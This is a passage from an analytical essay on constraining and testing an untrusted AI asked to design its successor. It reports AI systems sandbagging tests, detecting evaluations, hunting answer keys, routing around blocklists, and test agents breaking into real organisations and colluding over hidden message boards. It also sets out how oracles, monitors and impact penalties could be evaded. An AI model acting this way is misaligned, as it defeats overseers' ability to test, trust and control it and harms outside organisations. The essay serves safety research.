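The laboratory has no supply of successor designs from experts with a proven record, so it might draw them from its current AI. If one in 50 of those designs had a disastrous flaw, the limit on the chance of disaster at *q* = 0.01 would be 200%, which guarantees nothing. An AI that imitates careful researchers would be a better source, but the limit would still depend on how often it does something terrible. To be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than one in a million plans, the staff would have to check about three million plans and find no disasters.

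A trustworthy base can also be too weak. If only one in a trillion of the designs that researchers might propose would work, finding one takes 40 bits of selection. To keep the risk of disaster below 1 in 10,000 at that level, the share of disastrous designs in the base must be below one in 10 quadrillion, which nobody could establish by testing. And if none of the designs would work, the quantilizer can't find one at any setting, because it only chooses among options in the base.

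MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid building a maximiser if its base distribution made building one very unlikely. This is a reasonable hope for an AI that manages a warehouse, but it is less reassuring for the laboratory. The laboratory wants a powerful successor, so nearly every plan in the base distribution includes building one.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The reason is that the bounds on individual choices multiply. One choice at *q* = 0.01 makes any option at most 100 times as likely as in the base. Six such choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to 100⁶, or a trillion, times as likely, which is again about 40 bits. While the risks only add up if each choice carries its own separate risk, the bound becomes too loose to help if a disaster needs six steps that each look harmless. Choosing a complete plan once avoids this multiplication,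 though agents that respond to events as they happen have to make many choices.

Random choice gives little protection if all the best options share a fault. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one of its examples, two common methods for adding randomness to an agent's choices leave it in the same situation almost all the time, however much randomness its designers add. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies doesn't necessarily help either, because many of them may earn their reward in the same situation, where the signal is wrong. The paper proposes ensuring that the policies earn their reward in different situations. If a policy does well in many situations, the signal is very unlikely to be wrong in all of them.

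In the laboratory, too, if the 50 best designs all score well because of one blind spot in the honesty test, picking one at random is no safer than picking the best. The staff would do better to choose among designs that did well on unrelated tests.

### Oracles with few possible answers

Another way to limit an AI is to restrict what it can tell people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and could say at least one thing that would let it escape. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have written in advance. A choice from *k* answers conveys at most log₂*k* bits, so a list of 32 answers allows at most five bits. If none of the listed answers would lead to an escape, the oracle can't escape by answering.

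The oracle can still do useful work. Armstrong's *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of choosing among a million possible AI safety projects. The funders pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random. After a year they compare the two and reward the oracle if its choice did better. They don't need to define a good project in advance, because a sufficiently capable oracle can predict how they will judge the results. But choosing from a million projects lets the oracle convey about 20 bits of information.

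Dividing a long answer between two oracles can defeat the limit. Suppose the staff believe that any five-bit message is safe but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle can send only 32 different messages, but together they can send 1,024 combinations, one of which might persuade the staff to release both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise splitting a question only if people can check and reward each part before asking for the next. A single oracle's objective must cover only its current answer, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over its answers to many questions.

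A short answer can also bring about what it predicts. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy those shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

Choosing a successor is a poor question by this standard, because the staff will build whichever design the oracle names. Suppose they ask it to choose among 32 designs and promise to reward it according to the results a year later. If one design would lead to an AI that takes over the laboratory and its scoring system, that AI could give the oracle the highest possible reward, and the oracle's five-bit answer is enough to bring this about. A commenter on *Contest* similarly notes that an oracle might recommend against the action that would stop a dangerous AI. The staff can prevent the takeover by listing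 only safe designs, but they asked for help because they couldn't tell which designs were safe.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to study how much people can gain from an adviser they don't trust. A chess player would get advice from a much stronger program, which would be set up to help the player either win or lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. Researchers could vary the length of the messages and see when players did better by ignoring them. Oracles would look less useful if players should ignore any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if the threshold were 20%. Miller and colleagues call the oracle approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best.

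### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. With a small probability, an automated system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the staff shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer.

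The scoring has to make an accurate answer the best one. Suppose the question is what some quantity *F* will turn out to be, and the oracle answers *o*. If its score is −(*F* − *o*)², its average score is

−Var(*F*) − (E(*F*) − *o*)²

Here E(*F*) and Var(*F*) are the expected value and variance of *F* when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change either of them, so it gets its best average score by answering *o* = E(*F*).

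The answer then describes a world in which nobody saw it, and that world may differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Public predictions influenced investors, so a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but stayed well above zero when people did.

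The automated system can only score questions whose true answers it can obtain. If the staff ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment in the cases where the oracle's answer stays hidden. That is acceptable for a drug trial, but to ask whether a successor would be safe in general use, the staff would have to be willing to put it into general use without seeing the oracle's answer. The design is better suited to narrower questions, such as how often a model with a certain kind of training will lie in a contained experiment.

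One contestant proposed asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on an alignment research forum, so that people could read them early. The oracle would have no motive to manipulate anyone, but another commenter asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. An accurate prediction would then show people the manipulative posts. The contestant suggested a private forum, which helps only if its members would notice an AI's influence on their own work.

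### Drawing lots among an optimiser's answers

Quantilizing requires drawing options from the base distribution, which is impractical if good options are extremely rare. In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Fischer lets a powerful and untrustworthy AI do the search but removes most of its choice over which result to return.

Let *S* be the set of satisfactory answers, meaning those that pass the staff's check. Let *D* be the dangerous answers within *S*, which pass the check but also serve some purpose of the AI's own. The staff randomly pick a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1 in a way that behaves like a lottery. They accept only a satisfactory answer with the number 0. Fischer proves two limits, where |*D*| and |*S*| are the sizes of the sets:

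- The chance that any dangerous answer has the number 0 is at most |*D*|/*m*.
- The chance that no satisfactory answer has the number 0 is less than *m*/|*S*|.

Suppose there are a trillion satisfactory answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the staff set *m* to 100 million. The chance that any dangerous answer qualifies in the lottery is at most 1 in 100,000. About 10,000 satisfactory answers should qualify, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 10,000. Even an AI of unlimited intelligence could not return a dangerous answer that failed to qualify.

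The AI has to search about 27 bits harder, because its target is now 100 million times smaller. As *m* approaches the size of *S*, only about one satisfactory answer qualifies, so the result is nearly a random pick from *S*. Fischer's method then approximates a quantilizer whose base gives every possible answer equal weight.

The proof works only if dangerous answers are much rarer than satisfactory ones. Fischer argues that they should be, because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that few satisfactory answers can be part of one. In the comments, the writer Gwern replies that an answer can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. An oracle might give a detailed plan for curing cancer that stores its data in an online database and never mentions changing the default password. Outsiders then copy the oracle from a backup. Nothing in the plan is hostile, and most plans might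 have a gap like this, in which case choosing among them at random wouldn't help.

Fischer answers that the method is meant to remove a superintelligent adversary, and that people can deal with ordinary accidents by other means, such as keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. This answer is fair but incomplete. The staff would still be relying on their own ability to notice what a plan leaves out, and a design for a successor could have gaps in many more places than a database could.

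Another commenter doubts that dangerous answers are rare for very ambitious tasks, because the technology involved could often be used to take over the world. A similar problem arises with successor designs, even without a hostile AI. If most designs that pass the check are bad, as in the earlier example with a million designs, a lottery among them will usually pick a bad one.

The AI can also refuse to answer. If the staff get no answer at *m* = 100 million, they may suspect that the lottery is too strict and lower *m*. By the time *m* reaches 1,000, about one dangerous answer should qualify, and an AI that has been waiting for such an answer can return it. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles, but admits that they might all adopt the same strategy.

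The method looks most promising for problems such as finding a mathematical proof, where a program can check the answer and little else about it matters. Fischer still calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an oracle.

### Raising ability in steps

Developers could instead limit how capable the AI becomes. In 2016, Christiano described ALBA, a scheme for training an AI in stages. It assumes that developers can raise the learner's capability in steps by adjusting a setting, *c*. At the lowest setting, people can judge everything the learner does. After training it, they use several copies together to oversee a slightly stronger learner, then repeat the process. Together, the copies must be more capable than the learner they oversee, so a small increase in *c* must produce only a small increase in ability.

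Present-day training offers some settings of this kind, such as choosing a smaller network or stopping training early. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised one model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers can save versions of a model at many points during such a run.

But a model's ability can still increase after training if it uses more computation to answer. When DeepSeek had the finished model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 86.7% without further training. Also in 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Its accuracy on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%. Developers can therefore adjust a model's ability in small steps by changing how much computation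 it uses to answer. Anyone with a copy of the model can also increase that amount, so the staff would have to test the model with at least as much computation as anyone might later give it.

The staff also need to measure what each setting does, which is harder because a model can hide its ability. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately got chemistry questions wrong after reading that a high score could prevent its deployment. In an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute the same year, one team trained some models to underperform on tests, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Detection methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well.

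Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability. This is useful to developers, but it also shows that measured ability can rise suddenly when *c* has hardly changed. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a sudden rise didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Both results show that a low score isn't proof of low ability, though o3's behaviour came from a staged test and the other models were imitating the problem on instruction, so we can't infer how often ordinary models hide their abilities. On the earlier invented scale, where systems become dangerous at 80, a model at 85 that hid 20 points would appear to be at 65. When a commenter suggests training the weakest system that can do the job, Fischer raises the same difficulty and also doubts that ability can be measured on a single scale.

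### What throttling costs

Limiting an AI's search makes it safer, but it also limits the search for good alignment ideas and leaves more of that work to people. If finding a design takes 40 bits of selection and a quantilizer at *q* = 0.01 supplies 6.6, people have to supply the other 33 or so. They could divide the work into six stages and use the quantilizer at each one, but the combined selection can then become unsafe unless people can judge each intermediate result well enough to reject the bad ones.

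Throttling works best when a modest improvement is enough. A laboratory that wanted a somewhat better test for deception could take the best of 100 ideas from its own researchers. The risk would be at most 100 times that of their usual ideas, which for most such tests would still be tiny. A new theory of alignment would be harder to get this way, because the researchers might have to produce billions of ideas before one was right.

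Competitors may not accept the same limits. A rival that takes the best of a million options gets about 20 bits from each choice, three times as many as the laboratory gets. Fischer concedes that the lottery method doesn't solve this problem, but says it might help if developers cooperated or if the first to reach superintelligence had enough of a lead to be careful. Gwern is less hopeful and points out that people once expected to keep powerful AI away from the internet, but then connected language models to it.

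A limit on optimisation is also easy to loosen. The operator of a quantilizer can change *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the scores will probably improve at once. The highest possible risk of disaster in the earlier example would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but the operator could use the new setting dozens of times without seeing anything go wrong.

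## Writing the constraints for a test system

Whatever limits the laboratory puts on its AI, the staff will want to test the AI first where a mistake can do little damage. They could run a copy on an isolated computer, ask it to design a small successor there, watch how both behave, and relax the restrictions if all goes well.

Somebody has to write those restrictions, though, and a statement of what an AI must not do is also a specification. It looks easier to write than a statement of human values, because the staff only want to keep the AI's effects inside the machine.

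### One rule in five drafts

Suppose the staff begin with the rule *Change nothing outside the test machine*. Taken literally, it forbids the report, which is the only thing they want from the test. The report will change what its readers believe and then what they do, and they would have no reason to read it if it couldn't. The staff can exempt the machine's use of electricity and the heat it gives off, but the report's effects are harder to exempt.

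The second draft is *Change nothing outside the test machine except through the report*. This permits the report but doesn't limit its effects. The AI would still comply if its report persuaded the staff to connect the machine to the internet, or gave them a design with a flaw that appeared only after launch. Shortening the report, as with an oracle that picks from a list, would reduce the danger but also remove most of the usefulness.

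The staff then add *and influence readers only by telling them the truth*. But a full record of the test might run to a million pages, so the AI has to leave out nearly all of it. A selective report can mislead even if every sentence is true, like the earlier report that gave only the best three of fifty honesty tests. The rule needs a standard for fair selection, and the obvious one is to include whatever the readers would want to know.

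So the fourth draft is *Influence people only in ways the staff intend*. This excludes the manipulative report, but it depends on what "intend" means. Suppose the report reveals a serious fault, the staff cancel the project, and a competitor overtakes them. If they intended only the effects they had foreseen, the AI has broken the rule by telling them something surprising. If they intended every effect they would approve of on reflection, the AI has to work out which effects those are. That is extrapolated volition on a small scale, and it is also the problem the staff asked the AI to solve when they requested goals for its successor. They would therefore need a trustworthy answer to that problem before they could write the rule for testing whether to trust the AI's answer.

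A sensible laboratory would probably settle for a fifth draft, *Do only what is on this list, and ask before doing anything else*. The list might allow the AI to read certain files, run certain programs and write ten pages. The staff would then not have to define intention for most of what the AI does, though they would still have to judge its requests and the ten pages it writes.

A language model will usually understand a vague rule such as "don't touch the live systems" as well as a new employee would, so a model that is trying to comply can be expected to behave sensibly. But the staff are running the test because they don't know whether their model is trying to comply.

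### The nearest unblocked strategy

Another approach is to forbid bad behaviour as it turns up. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains that when programmers add a penalty that covers an AI's top-ranked option *X*, the new top option is often *X*′, the one most like *X* that escapes the penalty.

The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. Once it can plan more ambitiously, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the penalties don't cover, then to building a separate machine to administer heroin, then to paying humans to do it, and then to an advertising campaign. After each penalty, it changes its plan only enough to get round the wording. Eventually it goes back to taking out the rubbish,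 and the programmers think they have finished. But it keeps getting more capable, and once they can no longer edit its goals, it finds that it can alter people's brains directly.

Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The AI must search for whatever achieves some result, the options must be too varied for anyone to list, and people must be unable to define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since a programmer can check all nine squares for one that works like the centre. Chess fails the third, because winning can be defined exactly in a program. A computer connected to anything interesting easily meets the second condition, so the article recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not.

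In the comments, a writer who is evidently Christiano agrees that patching won't work, but he counts this against one kind of design and not against AI in general. That design maximises a goal, with penalties added to rule out particular bad solutions. It looks so hopeless to him that he doubts reasonable people will build it. The article's author expects advanced agents to end up maximising something anyway.

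Language models can behave like systems built around a written goal with penalties attached, even though they aren't built that way. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes a test of how well Claude Opus 4.6 could find obscure information online. The model worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic found that blocklists were not always effective, because the model frequently found other routes. The people who wrote the blocklists knew the test well and still missed some of these routes, though this doesn't prove that every list of prohibitions will fail.

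### Penalising impact in general

A general rule against large effects would avoid the need to name each bad one. The most developed version of this idea is an "impact penalty", which lowers an agent's reward the more the agent disturbs its surroundings.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty works better than a ban. A robot crossing a room should walk round a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking either one is irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette. A penalty of the right size outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

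The penalty needs a baseline to compare the world with and a measure of the difference. One simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible and earns the maximum penalty, so the agent can break another 99 for nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure "relative reachability", the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state:

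*d*(*c*; *b*) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0)

Here *c* is the current state, *b* is the baseline, *N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*x*; *s*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps rising.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, and called the method attainable utility preservation. Designers who get an agent's goal wrong can correct it later, unless the agent has already done something that puts the right goal out of reach. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but an action that ruins the agent's ability to pursue many other goals has probably ruined its ability to pursue that one too. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

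penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward becomes

reward for the task − λ × penalty/scale

The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose an AI on the test machine has to free some disk space. It has four auxiliary goals, two of which depend on old test records, and it could score 10 on each goal if it did nothing. The scale is therefore 40. With λ = 0.5, some invented numbers give this result:

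| Action | Reward for the task | Attainable scores on the four goals | Penalty/scale | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old records | 1.00 | 2, 4, 10, 10 | 14/40 = 0.35 | 0.825 |
| Compress the old records | 0.90 | 9, 9, 10, 10 | 2/40 = 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Take over a second machine | 1.00 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 0.750 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |

The AI compresses the records, although nobody told it they mattered. It also leaves the second machine alone, because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If λ were below 1/3, it would delete the records.

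Penalising gains also matters for an off switch. An agent that expects people to switch it off can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of them. An agent that had the full version of the penalty and could predict the consequences of its actions several steps ahead behaved well in all five. In one test of a simpler version, five random goals were enough. The result is impressive because the goals carried no information about what the designers wanted, though each world was small enough for an agent to learn almost completely.

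### Compared with what, and for the sake of which goals?

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it will try to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a customer eats a dish at the end of a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt before it reached the customer.

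The agent could instead compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had never acted. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a continuing disturbance. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

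Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but this can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, with each later step worth 99.6% of the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. People will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it now gets the agent 250 points, but if it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step and get 249. The penalty is therefore 1 point instead of 250, and in the experiment the simpler version of the agent disabled the switch. Looking further ahead solved this, but the designers had to know how far ahead to look.

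Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. An agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The laboratory could face a worse version of this problem if its AI predicted that a competitor's system would soon cause a catastrophe. The baseline would then include the catastrophe, and a successor that did similar damage might register as a small change.

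Another problem is that the penalty protects only what the auxiliary goals depend on. In the disk-space example, it protected the records only because two of the goals depended on them. With four goals about processing speed, deleting the records would have carried no penalty. Similarly, an AI whose auxiliary goals all concern files and programs could, without penalty, write a report that misled everyone who read it. Random goals covered everything in a small grid, but nobody can draw a random goal over every possible state of the world and work out how attainable it is. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals from the agent's earlier tasks, such as handling vases and cleaning floors. That seems reasonable for a factory robot. For an AI that advises people, somebody would have to choose goals that become easier or harder to attain when the AI manipulates someone, which brings back the problem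 with "intended influence".

Designers also have to choose λ. In the grid experiments, when finishing a task ended the session, an agent with λ above 1 never finished, because it could achieve none of its auxiliary goals afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a way to adjust λ while the system runs, with guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would help with mistakes that are frequent and survivable, but a low long-run rate offers little protection if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

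Even a perfect impact penalty would suit the test better than the product. The laboratory wants a highly capable successor, and almost any design for one will greatly change what the AI and everybody else can achieve. If λ is high enough to stop the AI from having large effects through its report, the AI won't provide a useful design, but if λ is low enough to allow a good design, it may also allow a bad one.

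### Why a good record may not last

If the constraints hold and the AI behaves well, the staff still have to decide what to conclude from its behaviour. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a possibility he called the "treacherous turn". An AI whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would correct it or switch it off if it didn't. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason. Its record would therefore stay good until it turned against them.

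The AI's choice depends on whether it can recognise a test. Suppose it would gain *G* by seizing a real opportunity and lose *L* if the opportunity turned out to be a test, and it puts the chance of a test at *p*. It will seize the opportunity if (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*. If *G* is nine times *L*, it holds back only when *p* is above 90%. A laboratory that can keep the AI unsure whether it is being tested might therefore keep it well behaved for some time. An AI that can reliably tell tests from real use can behave perfectly in every test and still seize a real opportunity.

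A model can also behave differently after testing without intending to deceive anyone, because the test left something out. If a model never came across somebody else's password during testing, its developers haven't seen what it would do with one. Occasionally the change is an improvement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the company tested it with the instructions and software that surround its public products.

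### Models that notice the test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Later figures are higher, but they measure different things.

An OpenAI study of November 2026 compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning included statements that they were under test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Anthropic's measure for its Mythos 5.2 model is stricter, because it counts only cases where signs of awareness inside the model connect to a choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,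 2026) puts this figure at 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports one laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

These percentages depend a lot on method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of models could change depending on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use. They also found that a question that revealed one model's awareness could work no better than chance on another.

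How a model behaves when it recognises a test matters more to the laboratory, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the OpenAI study, which measured whether models respected warnings, all six did worse under test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed what was being measured, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. They seem to have been trying to pass, but sometimes misjudged what the test required. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

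In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites more reassuring research by Knecht and colleagues, in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

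Both findings could be right, but for different models or different tests. The laboratory can't assume that a pass means the same thing for its next system as it did for the last. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Models may also notice more than they mention. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

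Researchers have some ways around this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave during tests as it did with real users. But they knew what they had hidden in the model, and a laboratory testing an unfamiliar successor would not have that knowledge.

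### When the test reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, two developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into real systems. In each case, the developer had relied on a statement about the test environment that turned out to be false.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered the systems of three real organisations across six runs.

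The staff wrote "You have no internet access", which was a description, when they needed a rule. Once somebody misconfigured a machine, the sentence was false, so it no longer constrained the models and misled them into thinking real computers were part of the exercise. "Do not use the internet" would still have applied. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to phrase boundaries as instructions and to state which targets are in scope (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

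The wording of the constraints was only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5, which uploaded malware to a public software library, noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic hopes that these differences reflect progress from one model to the next, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions there.

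OpenAI's tests in July depended on the agents being unable to reach the internet or one another, but they could do both. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack on Hugging Face.

The developers had also assumed that an agent with a hopeless task would give up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed to submit, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. The program made no such check, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores. A designer who had considered only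 what the real scoring program rewarded would not have predicted this.

An earlier repair failed in much the way Arbital would predict. At the start of July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had been using, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had found other ways to reach the internet and one another. The team had fixed the weakness it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and therefore still had reason to look for others.

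Wijk and colleagues found that these agents generally recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, though a few refused. This weakens the hope that a model that understands the spirit of a rule will follow it.

### Learning from each failure

Developers can fairly reply that this is what tests are for. A constraint that has survived many attempts to break it deserves more trust than an untested one. The agents caused limited harm, the companies found out, and both have changed their methods. Anthropic now checks that a test environment is sealed before using it, confirms that tasks are solvable, and runs a monitor that can block an attempted escape. OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is impossible. Testing also catches less obvious faults. Infobae reports that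 OpenAI's automated auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way and invented records.

The reply works for faults that appear in tests. Suppose a system has 20 faults. Eighteen each have a 50% chance of appearing in any round of testing, and the staff repair whatever they find. The other two appear only when the system is confident that it is in real use. After five rounds, on average about 0.6 of the 18 remain, and after ten rounds about 0.02. The tests now come back clean almost every time, but more rounds of the same testing would make the staff more confident without removing the other two faults.

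Somebody also has to notice the failure and understand it. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

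Improvements to a test can also become outdated. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that an environment which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Tests would have to be rebuilt for each successor, which might recognise the new ones as tests sooner than the staff expected.

Finally, learning from a failure requires that people can still act afterwards. OpenAI could stop the runs, lock away the model and warn Hugging Face. If a successor had copied itself beyond the staff's reach, or could prevent them from switching it off, its failure would also reveal the missing constraint, but the staff could no longer add it.

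## Checking the answer with proofs, AI critics and self-assessment

Because a successor might behave differently once it leaves the test system, the staff would also want to examine its design directly. The strongest defence of self-alignment is that checking a solution, as the staff would be doing here, is often much easier than finding one. If that holds for alignment, the laboratory can leave finding the solution to an AI it doesn't trust.

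### When checking is easier than finding

In 2020, researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. Anyone can confirm their answer in less than a second by multiplying the factors. This check would be just as reliable if the factors came from a hostile AI.

A formal proof has the same advantage. The author writes the theorem and every step in an exact language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Some devices also allow a complete test. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

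In these examples, somebody has stated exactly what counts as a right answer, and the check covers every case. The claim "this system is aligned" lacks both features. Nobody has an exact definition of alignment, and the claim covers every situation the system will ever meet, including those in which it is sure that nobody is watching.

The claim is also harder to confirm than to refute, because one bad input refutes it but no single run can show that such inputs don't exist. Like Christiano's imaginary search box, an untrusted AI can therefore help more in showing that a design is bad than that it is good.

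### An oracle for checkable problems

*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum post by jacobt, describes an oracle that accepts only problems whose answers a program can check quickly, such as proving a theorem or writing software to an exact specification. Each problem comes with a program that scores answers from 0 to 1 and a small penalty for each step of computation. For example, the oracle might have to choose numbers from 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that add up to zero. The answer 4, 5, −3 and −6 scores 1. If finding it took 200,000 steps, with a penalty of one millionth per step, the final score would be 0.8.

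The oracle treats improving its own code as another problem of this kind. It replaces its current version only with one that scores better on average on a set of sample problems, after a penalty for complexity that discourages memorised answers. The author expects this to be safe because no version is rewarded for what later versions do, so a version that hid an escape plan in its answers would gain nothing by it.

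Commenters doubt that selecting a system for short-term scores keeps its aims short-term, because humans evolved under selection for solving immediate problems and still have aims that go well beyond them. Another commenter points out that the owner could easily turn the oracle into an agent by asking it for a model that fits observations of the real world and then for a plan that achieves some goal in that model.

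The laboratory's main difficulty is the specification. Under the proposal, the oracle could write the program once people have a specification for a friendly AI. As jacobt points out, a specification only has to determine whether an answer is right, so one commenter goes too far in replying that anyone with an airtight specification would already have the AI. For example, mathematicians can say exactly what would count as a proof that P ≠ NP (that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve), although nobody has found one.

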